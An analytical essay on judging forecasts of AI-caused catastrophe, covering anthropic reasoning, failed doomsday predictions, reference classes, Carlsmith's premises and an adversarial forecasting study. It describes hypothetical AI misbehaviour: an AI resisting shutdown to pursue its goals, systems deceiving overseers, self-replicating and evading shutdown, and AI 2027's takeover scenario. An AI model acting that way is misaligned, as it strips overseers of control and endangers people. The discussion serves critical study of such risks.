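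An invented example with 100 planets illustrates the effect. Each planet has a 50% chance of a disaster that, when it happens, prevents intelligent life from ever appearing nine times out of ten. On average, 50 planets escape the disaster and produce intelligent life, and five more produce it despite the disaster. Only five of the 55 planets with anyone to study the record, or 9%, would show signs of the disaster, although its true frequency was 50%.

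Applied to AI, the argument is that anyone who asks in 2031 whether AI has killed everyone will find that it hasn't, however dangerous the preceding five years were. If that observation was guaranteed, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the years without a catastrophe are no evidence of how dangerous AI was.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that nobody could discover an extinction in their own past, but denies that this creates a bias like survivorship bias. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain, as when an investor looks only at funds that are still trading and concludes that funds rarely fail.

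One way to defend his conclusion is to count a person's existence as part of the evidence. Suppose your planet's record shows no disaster, but you don't know whether you live in a group of 100 dangerous planets like those in the example or in a group of 100 safe ones. Of the dangerous planets, 50 have both a clean record and someone to read it, while all 100 safe planets do. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so the clean record is good evidence of safety. If you instead take your existence for granted and compare only inhabited planets, 50 of the 55 dangerous ones have a clean record, which gives a ratio of 0.91. The dispute is largely over which calculation is right, and philosophers have not settled it.

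Thomas's side has a stronger case on AI than on ancient asteroids, because a woman who reads Hubinger's forecast in 2026 already exists. She can write down that it gives her a 94.9% chance of surviving this danger until 2031, and then find out whether she does. The philosopher John Leslie makes the same point with a firing squad. A prisoner who is unharmed after fifty marksmen fire at him should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death.

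Accepting the anthropic shadow argument changes the likelihood ratio for five years without a catastrophe only from 0.95 to 1, so the dispute matters little over short periods. The argument also applies only to disasters that leave no observers. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, more than seven billion people would survive to observe it. Both sides should therefore count the absence of such a disaster as evidence against forecasts that gave it a substantial probability.

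### Von Foerster's equation for doomsday

A forecast that expired in November 2026 shows how a careful fit to past data can go wrong. In 1960 the Austrian-American scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* that put doomsday on Friday 13 November 2026. They had collected estimates of the world's population over roughly two thousand years and found that this equation fitted them well:

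*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and the population approaches infinity. In von Foerster's equation, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, whereas in ordinary exponential growth every doubling takes the same time and the population stays finite at every date. The three scientists explained the accelerating growth by cooperation. Animals in a crowded habitat compete, but people can work together to get more out of nature, so a larger population might grow faster.

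The next table compares their equation with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population by the equation | Actual population | Annual growth by the equation | Actual annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1% |

The equation's forecast depended on the population growth rate continuing to rise. The rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell as women had fewer children, so by 1980 a reader could have seen that the mechanism was failing. Anyone who checked only the total population might have thought that doomsday was coming early, because the total stayed above the equation's prediction for about three decades after 1960.

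This case is a reason for caution about Alexander's argument that nobody has a compelling account of where AI progress will level off. Few people in 1960 could have said when population growth would slow, yet it slowed within a decade. That doesn't show that AI progress will slow too, but it does show that a long trend and a close fit are a poor substitute for knowing what causes the trend and whether those causes will continue.

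The exact day was partly a joke. The equation had a margin of error of about five and a half years in either direction, and Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* reports that von Foerster chose 13 November partly because it was his birthday. According to the article, researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in a Vienna palace when the day came. Many laughed at the prediction, but they also debated whether warnings of catastrophe help prevent it or make it worse.

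Some at the conference thought AI warnings might be making matters worse. If people keep hearing that a technology could outwit humanity and cripple vital infrastructure, governments may conclude that they must have it first, and investors may invest more. Luke Kemp, an existential risk researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, worried most about AI worsening existing problems such as mass surveillance and inequality. His research suggests that societies rarely collapse from a single cause.

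### The argument from earlier false alarms

Von Foerster is one of many people who wrongly predicted disaster, and sceptics often cite such failures against AI forecasts. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces popular fear of technological doom back to the years after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. Later generations feared nuclear blasts, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and a planet too hot to live on, but civilisation has survived so far. The article accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and must be assessed separately, but treats the pattern as grounds for suspicion.

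Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, gives two closer precedents for AI forecasts. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model, World3, to project population, industry, resources and pollution. Recht thinks AI forecasters have inherited the method of extending an exponential curve and letting charts and simulations make the conclusion look objective.

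These cases didn't all fail in the same way. Ehrlich's forecast had a date and plainly failed. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. There were terrible famines that decade, but nothing on that scale.

*The Limits to Growth* said that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if the trends of the time continued unchanged. Critics can point out, as Palladium does, that food and metals have become more abundant, but the hundred years don't end until about 2072.

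Decades of peace can't show that forecasts of what a large nuclear exchange would do were wrong, because no such exchange has happened. Palladium cites better evidence against the mechanism proposed for nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight for years. Smoke from oil fires in the 1991 Gulf War didn't rise as high as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere faster than the models implied.

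Baldwin was partly right. Bombers did burn cities, and the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people. But by Palladium's estimate, new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the war's deaths. Anyone counting failed forecasts would have to decide whether to include one that was right about the weapon but wrong about the scale.

Alexander replied to a simpler version of the argument on his blog in 2024. Some critics of AI fears had pointed out that rulers once feared coffee, which turned out to be harmless. Alexander could not see what the comparison showed about AI. He considered whether the critics were clumsily expressing a general rule that most technologies don't go wrong, and he answered that plenty of prophecies of mass death have come true, citing the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS.

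His examples are weaker than his logic, because hardly anybody forecast the Black Death or AIDS long before they began. They show that mass death happens, not that people are good at predicting it. But he is right that the coffee panic has no direct bearing on AI. Rulers centuries ago would have been just as likely to fear coffee whether or not AI was going to be dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

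Sceptics can make a better argument from the same history. If people raise the alarm about nearly every powerful technology, an alarm is weak evidence of danger. Suppose that prominent people predict disaster from 90% of dangerous technologies and 60% of harmless ones (both numbers are invented). A prediction of disaster would then multiply the odds that a technology is dangerous by only 1.5. Readers who were persuaded mainly by how many people are worried about AI should therefore become less confident, but the history of other alarms gives no reason to doubt a specific argument about how AI systems acquire their goals.

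### Warnings that people acted on

Counting every disaster that didn't happen as a failed forecast would penalize the most useful warnings, the ones that help prevent disasters. Hindustan Times reports that speakers in Vienna mentioned acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, where warnings and mounting evidence led governments to cut pollution. They also mentioned epidemic models, which inspired lockdowns and so helped prevent the worst outcomes they had predicted. Such warnings were forecasts of what would happen if nobody acted, so they no longer applied once people did.

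Anyone whose prediction failed can use the same defence, so it needs some checks. One is whether the forecaster stated the condition beforehand. Ehrlich can't use new crops and farming methods to excuse his forecast, because he had said that no emergency programme would prevent the famines. Another is whether the action was large enough and came early enough to explain the result. Countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it later began to recover, as the theory implied.

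Before the year 2000, programmers spent a long time repairing software that stored the year as two digits, and very little broke when 2000 began. Many people credit the repairs, though some countries and many small businesses that had done much less also had few serious failures. The repairs probably prevented real trouble, but the most extreme forecasts still look exaggerated.

AI forecasters who want to use this defence later can set its terms now, as Lifland and colleagues did by making their 2027 forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. If no superhuman AI researcher appears, the forecast will be untested if companies paused for a year, but the forecasters won't be able to credit their own warnings if companies carried on at full speed.

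### Choosing the past cases

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate a starting probability for a new one. Palladium's history contains about eight technological dooms, counting the nuclear and environmental variants separately, and none has come true. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the probability of success on the next trial after *n* failures and no successes is 1 / (*n* + 2). With eight failures that is 10%, which happens to match the median in the survey of AI researchers. If we merge the three nuclear fears into one, there are six failures and the probability is 12.5%. If we add a hundred street preachers and religious groups whose dates have passed, it falls to 0.9%. The rule treats every case as equally relevant, so the result depends mostly on which cases we include.

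No list of past extinction forecasts could include a success, because nobody would have survived to compile it. Their record of failure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though on Thomas's view it still counts for something. If ten independent forecasters had each been right to give extinction a 50% chance, humanity would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of surviving all ten. Forecasts of famine or social collapse are better evidence about the judgement of people who predict disaster, because survivors could have recorded any successes. Ehrlich's failure should therefore worry a believer more than any number of failed extinction forecasts.

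Believers can propose narrower classes of past cases. In 2008, plaintiffs sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, on the grounds that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that the collider was safe, but AI researchers have reached no such agreement about AI. A class restricted to technologies that many of their own developers considered a threat to humanity would contain few cases besides nuclear weapons. Believers might also look at encounters between more and less capable groups, which often went badly for the weaker side. But in those cases nobody had built, trained or tested the stronger side beforehand.

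Recht himself distinguishes AI from the population forecasts, arguing that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts" because they describe what wealthy companies say they want to build. Nobody was spending trillions of dollars to cause the famines Ehrlich predicted. If Recht is right, the record of Ehrlich and World3 is a poor guide to whether the companies will succeed in building superintelligence. It may still be a reasonable guide to whether superintelligence would then kill everyone, since the companies aren't trying to make that happen.

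No rule picks out the correct reference class, and people tend to choose one that gives the answer they already favoured. A sensible reader could try several and use the range of results, from under 1% to more than 10%, as a rough prior. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental doom forecasts, is sceptical of p(doom) but does not treat earlier false alarms as a reason to dismiss AI's dangers. It recommends examining the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the numbers.

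## Judging a forecast that does not say how the catastrophe happens

Readers can examine a pathway to catastrophe only if someone has described it. Many believers don't describe one. Some think they don't have to, because they expect humanity to lose to a superintelligence the way a beginner expects to lose to a chess champion, without knowing the winning moves in advance.

### The demand for a mechanism

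Pinker objects that uncertainty accumulates. In the dialogue that Marginal Revolution excerpted, he wrote that the believers' deduction "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals". Someone who is 80% sure of each of five links, given the ones before it, should be only 33% sure of the whole chain. A believer who doesn't state the links still depends on them, but nobody else can check them. Pinker does worry about dangers whose workings are better understood. *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, IT之家's Chinese news summary of his September letter, lists bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents.

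The economist Tyler Cowen, who found Pinker harsh but largely agreed with him, wanted a refereed paper in a leading science journal with a formal model showing that the risk is high. In *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), he described asking GPT-4 and a number of people who ought to know about such papers, one of whom replied "zero". He argued that if the chance of catastrophe were 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to model "the basic mechanics and interlocking pieces". In a podcast interview he compared the case with epidemics and climate change, where critics can inspect a model's assumptions and test it against data. He granted that the lack of a paper didn't make the claims wrong.

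The case for demanding a mechanism is strongest when the forecast is most confident. Anyone who gives extinction a 95% probability must think that nearly every way of avoiding it will fail, and we can reasonably ask how they know. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the essay from AI as Normal Technology, imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, and point out that anyone would ask for evidence. Someone who says 5% can hold that view while admitting they understand the subject poorly, but even a low number needs some support.

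Richard Ngo, who then worked on OpenAI's governance team, answered Cowen in Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023). He agreed that alignment researchers had written too few formal papers, and he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk. In that paper, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) argue from explicit assumptions that a sufficiently advanced agent trained by reward would try to seize control of the reward, with catastrophic results. Ngo doubted that a formal model would add much. He wanted to show that it was credible that AI systems would seek power against their makers' wishes, and a machine learning conference published his paper on this hypothesis in 2024. Neither paper calculates the probability of a catastrophe.

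A model alone wouldn't have satisfied Cowen. A reader built a simple model in which AI systems became better aligned at first, then much worse once they could deceive their overseers. According to the reader, Cowen thought the model was cool but not actual evidence, and the reader agreed.

### Chess, melting ice and endpoints without a path

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. An amateur will lose to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, though nobody can foresee the moves it will use, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. If a conflict with a superintelligence were like this, leaving out the path would not be a flaw in the forecast. Any path a human described would probably be wrong,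 because the machine would find a better one.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that we can predict who will win a chess game without predicting the moves, and that ice will melt in hot water without predicting where each molecule will go. The chess prediction is safe because people have measured the gap in skill and the contest is well defined. The ice prediction is safe because nearly all the paths the molecules could take lead to the same outcome. People dispute whether each of these conditions holds for superintelligence.

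Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If two players' ratings differ by *D* points, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Under the Elo formula, a gap of 800 points gives the weaker player an expected score of about 1%, and a gap of 2,000 points about 0.001%. The formula works because players have tested it in a huge number of games, but nobody has a rating for humanity against a superintelligence.

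Believers can at least show that AI systems differ in general ability and that newer ones have more of it. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He mocks the objection that intelligence has too many dimensions to compare by citing a 2017 joke paper, which argued that size has too many dimensions as well, so no machine could ever be larger than a human. He accepts that present systems are much better at some tasks than others, but expects further progress to raise even their weakest skills above the human level.

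Benchmarks can measure some of the gap between AI and human abilities. But Elo ratings predict chess results because they come from chess games, whereas most benchmarks consist of questions and tasks, and none involves overpowering a society that fights back. The starting position also matters. A strong player who begins with an extra queen can beat a program that would easily win on equal terms, and humanity would begin in control of the power stations, factories and armies. Believers reply that companies are already giving AI systems access to much of this, and that a patient AI could wait for more.

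The contest would also be much less well defined than chess, which has two players, fixed rules and a board that both can see. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of the book, argues that a superintelligence would face markets, societies and ecosystems that react to what it does. No amount of computing power provides a shortcut for predicting some of these systems. A believer can reply that the AI needs only to predict better than its opponents, as Stockfish beats people without having solved chess. It might also find moves that people don't know exist, such as a new kind of pathogen. These are good reasons not to feel safe, but they don't support near certainty. An amateur is certain to lose to Stockfish partly because the rules of chess exclude surprises, whereas either side might be surprised in an open contest.

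The chess analogy also assumes that the machine is playing against us. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss whether Stockfish "wants" to win as a question about word choice, and The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that whether an AI wants anything affects what it will do. Stockfish does win whatever word we use, but its programmers built it to win, and whether a superintelligence would have goals opposed to ours is the point in dispute. Reason's review similarly complains that the book defines intelligence as predicting and steering the world, and so assumes that anything intelligent will act on it, though an economist, for example, can understand markets without directing them. The review also claims that language models cannot act, which is out of date now that companies train them to carry out long tasks on computers.

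Ice melts in hot water because, at that temperature, the molecules have vastly more ways to be liquid than to be solid. Believers think something similar holds for goals, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified example, an agent that is switched off gets one outcome, while an agent that stays on can choose among nine. If we assign values to the ten outcomes at random, the best one is among the nine 90% of the time, so 90% of possible goals favour staying on. An agent with one of these goals would resist being switched off even if it had no desire to dominate, which answers Pinker's complaint that these scenarios confuse intelligence with such a desire.

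The argument depends on whether goals produced by training resemble goals drawn at random. Developers are trying to produce goals that make the AI accept correction, and Turner has warned against using his theorems to predict what trained systems will do. An AI could also prevail over people without killing them all, if killing them would make its goals harder to achieve or if those goals included some regard for them. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the AI would win, they need a separate argument that nobody would survive.

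A believer can therefore reasonably decline to name the moves, but must still defend the premises about skill, conflict and goals. Naming some moves also helps critics identify what they doubt. In a blog post named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson takes the book's warning seriously but suspects unacknowledged practical bottlenecks at the stage where an AI releases self-replicating nanotechnology that covers the Earth within hours or days. A commenter named Evgenii goes further, saying that every such scenario he had seen relied on AI being indistinguishable from magic.

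### Hand-washing, continental drift and the memory of water

People have been right about a cause long before anyone could explain how it worked. In 1847 the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis investigated why childbed fever killed so many more mothers in the Vienna ward staffed by doctors and medical students than in the one staffed by midwives. The doctors and students also dissected corpses, so he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate in their ward fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. Semmelweis blamed particles from the corpses but couldn't say how they caused the disease, and many doctors rejected his conclusion. Germ theory explained it decades later.

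The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener also lacked a workable mechanism when he argued in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart. He could point to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak to move a continent. Most geologists accepted drift only in the 1960s, after magnetic patterns in the ocean floor showed that the floor was spreading.

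In another case, the lack of a mechanism was a sound reason for disbelief. In 1988 the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that a solution of antibodies still affected white blood cells after dilution by a factor of up to 10^120. At that dilution almost certainly no antibody remained, so no known chemical process could have caused the effect. The journal's editor, John Maddox, published the paper on condition that he could send investigators to the laboratory. When the investigators hid from the experimenters which tubes held the diluted antibodies and which held plain water, the effect disappeared.

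Semmelweis and Wegener had each observed something they couldn't explain. Benveniste's result conflicted with well-tested chemistry, which was a good reason to check his observations more strictly. No known law of nature rules out an AI catastrophe, so a sceptic can't reject it as chemists rejected Benveniste's claim, although some particular steps might be physically impossible. But believers have no evidence like Semmelweis's count of deaths before and after hand-washing, because nobody has observed what a superintelligence does.

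### The Russo-Williamson thesis

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that to establish that one thing causes another, scientists normally need evidence that the two are correlated and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. A correlation alone may come from a third factor that causes both, and another mechanism may cancel or outweigh a plausible one.

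In heart medicine, a plausible mechanism led doctors to a wrong prediction. They knew that patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and that certain drugs suppressed the irregular beats, so they reasonably expected the drugs to save lives. But in a trial reported in 1989, 56 of the 730 patients who took encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 who took a placebo.

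Critics think the thesis demands too much. Jeremy Howick argues that well-run comparative studies can establish a cause without evidence of a mechanism, and cites Semmelweis as an example. Donald Gillies argues that researchers established that smoking causes heart disease before they established how. Defenders reply that scientists need only good evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. On that reading, Semmelweis met much of the requirement, because a sharp fall in deaths after a deliberate change is itself evidence that a mechanism connects the two.

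For superintelligence there is no correlation to study, so even Howick's more lenient rule doesn't help believers. They have to rely on the mechanism, which experiments on weaker systems can only partly support. The heart drugs show how risky that is, because their mechanism had far better support and the prediction was still wrong. This counts against near certainty, but it doesn't make the catastrophe improbable, since a claim can be probable without being established. The same objection applies to a sceptic who is sure that developers will correct each fault as it appears, because that mechanism is also untested on a superintelligence.

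### Why a detailed story is persuasive

A forecaster may answer the demand for a mechanism with a detailed story. Each added detail makes the story easier to imagine, but it also makes the story less probable or leaves its probability unchanged, because the probability that two things both happen can't be greater than the probability of either one.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, documented the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more likely than a broader event that includes it. One group of students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for one caused by the earthquake, even though the first category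 includes the second. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group put the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%, while another put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break at 0.47%. Gerd Gigerenzer and others have objected that people don't always take "probable" in its mathematical sense, and that they make fewer errors when asked how many cases out of a hundred. But the forecasters had to give numerical probabilities, so this objection explains their error less well.

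*AI 2027* is a useful test because it has both dates and details. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to speed up research on the next. Chinese spies steal one of the systems in early 2027. By September the company has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and has goals its makers didn't intend. The company's safety team finds evidence of this, and an oversight committee has to decide whether to continue. In one ending, the committee returns to weaker systems that people can understand, and humanity survives. In the other, it continues, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. That successor and its Chinese counterpart then agree on a joint system called Consensus-1, supposedly to keep the peace.

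Consensus-1 builds factories and solar panels around people for about three months, until they get in its way. In the passage Pinker quotes, it then releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the survivors. Wennerberg also quotes the next sentence, in which robots scan the victims' brains and store copies.

These exact events almost certainly won't happen, but that is little evidence about whether a catastrophe will. The dozen weapons, the spray and the brain scans could all be wrong without affecting the main argument. That argument depends on AI speeding up AI research, on training producing unintended goals, on people overruling a safety warning, and on the AI systems gaining control of enough industry to do without humans. The forecast is best judged by the probability of those steps alone. The story as a whole shows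 only that its authors can describe a path from present companies to extinction, which partly answers Pinker's "preposterous". Aaronson found its timescale aggressive, especially towards the end, but wouldn't rule out much of it.

Writing down the mechanism also allowed critics to find faults in it, which they could not have done with a bare announcement that AI will kill us all. The forecast relied partly on how quickly the length of task an AI can complete was doubling. One version of the model assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings then take only fifty months (5 divided by 0.1), whatever length of task they start from. This is the same kind of curve as von Foerster's, and a blogger called titotal objected to it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The forecasters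 have since revised their dates and graded the scenario's early predictions.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, took a more cautious approach. He divided the forecast into six premises instead of telling a story, set a deadline of 2070 and gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power.

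| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars | 65% | 13.5% |
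| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is correct and gives about 5%. The outcome is a permanent loss of power, which need not kill everyone, so the figure for extinction alone would be lower. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Doubling the third premise to 80% would alone raise it that far. A reader who now considers the first premise certain but keeps the other original numbers would get 7.9%.

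This format shows people where they disagree, but it doesn't make the individual guesses more reliable. Carlsmith reported that low and high values he found plausible gave overall probabilities from about 0.1% to about 40%. Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, put the probability above 75%. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that such numbers don't come from a validated method therefore still applies.

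*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* also identifies several premises behind the believers' argument, but multiplying all their probabilities to estimate the chance of catastrophe would be a mistake. One premise is that a very difficult engineering programme could align a superintelligence. Believers need it for their plan to prevent the catastrophe, and the catastrophe becomes more likely if it is false.

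### Whether a chain of stages understates the risk

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article by Nate Silver, which listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, but he won it.

According to Yudkowsky, people who reason this way make three errors. They don't raise their estimates for the later stages enough to reflect what success at the earlier ones would show. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, and so is more likely to survive the fifth. They are also reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%, so they can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages. Someone who gives each of six stages 80% gets an overall probability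 of 26%, but if they split every stage in two and still give each one 80%, they get 7%. They also forget that the event could happen by a route that skips some of the stages.

Carlsmith avoids some of this, since his probabilities are conditional and he gives one premise 95%. But his total leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to build weapons, so it isn't a complete p(doom).

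The reply to Yudkowsky is that these are reasons to correct a chain, and someone who states a single overall number may be making the same errors where readers can't see them. One surprising nomination also doesn't show that such estimates are usually too low. Listing many routes to an event can make estimates too high. In an experiment by Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. When other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%.

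*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) argues that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, so failure at any one of them could be fatal. Moderate doubt about each step then produces a high p(doom), whereas in Carlsmith's argument, where the steps are requirements for catastrophe, it produces a low one. Readers can check whether the framing is biasing their estimate by estimating both chains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that catastrophe requires six things and survival requires four, each with a 60% chance. That gives 5% for catastrophe and 13% for survival. Since one or the other must happen, the two should add up to 100%, so some of the steps must be more likely than the reader assumed or not required.

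## Finding nearer events on which believers and sceptics disagree

Nobody can yet observe what a superintelligence does, but some premises of the catastrophe forecast have consequences that people could observe within a few years. An intermediate prediction is a prediction about one of these consequences on which believers and sceptics disagree. A believer and a sceptic can look for such predictions in four steps.

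1. List events that bear on the forecast and that people could observe within a few years, with a rule for deciding whether each has happened.
2. Before anything happens, have each side write down its probability for each event, and what its probability of catastrophe would become if the event happened.
3. Drop the events to which both sides give about the same probability, because they can't separate the two views.
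4. When the deadline arrives, use the likelihood ratio to update the odds between the two views.

### When the evidence favours one side and the gap grows

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a believer gives catastrophe a 30% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%. The believer also gives a 20% chance, and the sceptic 5%, that within three years an AI system will keep itself running on outside computers for a month against its developers' wishes. If this happens, the likelihood ratio is 4 in the believer's favour, so an onlooker who had thought the two views equally credible should now give the believer's view an 80% probability.

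The event can leave the believer and the sceptic further apart. If the believer had written that it would raise the chance of catastrophe to 40%, and the sceptic had written 5%, the gap between them would grow from 29 percentage points to 35.

We can calculate their estimates if the event doesn't happen from the numbers they have already given. A person's present probability must equal the average of their possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. For the believer, 30% = (0.2 × 40%) + (0.8 × *x*), where *x* is the estimate if the event doesn't happen, so *x* is 27.5%.

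| Probability of catastrophe | Before | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 30% | 40% | 27.5% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Gap | 29 points | 35 points | 26.7 points |
| Onlooker who began undecided between them | 15.5% | 33% | 13% |

An event can provide evidence without producing agreement because the two depend on different judgements. The ratio of 4 compares how well each person predicted the event, while the gap depends on how closely each connects it with everyone dying. The event surprised the sceptic, who now thinks catastrophe five times as likely as before but still gives it only a 1 in 20 chance, perhaps expecting people to find the runaway system and shut it down.

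The gap between the believer and the sceptic has grown in percentage points but shrunk when measured in odds. The believer's odds were 42 times the sceptic's before the event and are 13 times the sceptic's after it. For a reader who belongs to neither side, the gap matters less than the onlooker's estimate in the last row of the table, which has doubled.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration

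The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find nearer events on which believers and sceptics disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute is a nonprofit that studies forecasting, and Tetlock is one of its researchers. It published the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in March 2024.

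The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics: nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were experts who worried about AI. The institute found them through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median believer 31.

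Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse so severe that civilisation would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The believers' median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six believers who lowered their estimates gave a reason unconnected with the sceptics' arguments: politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

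Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap that remained. Both sides also thought powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median believer 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they differed greatly about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, which the median believer expected by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450. The believers gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being. Part of the dispute is therefore about when the harm would come, and events before 2030 can do little to settle that.

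The most useful question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median believer 25%.

Even this question would do little to narrow the disagreement between one pair of participants, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a believer, put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Blake's estimate would rise only to 0.22% while Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap from 22.7 points to about 30. If METR didn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Both thought the negative result more likely.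 The institute calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap by 1.2 points, or about 5%. Most of that convergence would come from Yael lowering the estimate after a negative result.

Arithmetic partly explains the low yield. Someone who puts the catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. A very confident sceptic must therefore expect most nearer events to change their forecast only a little.

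The answer to one question would, on average, have widened the gap between the two sides. The question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their probability of catastrophe by 2030. If they did, the median believer's probability would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. The institute thinks participants would mainly take such a change of mind as a sign that new information had appeared. That may be sensible, but a reader outside both groups would still need to know what the information was.

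Several popular topics were useless as tests. Faster American economic growth, a law requiring AI systems to be tested before release, and a partisan split over AI would each have left both sides' median estimates unchanged.

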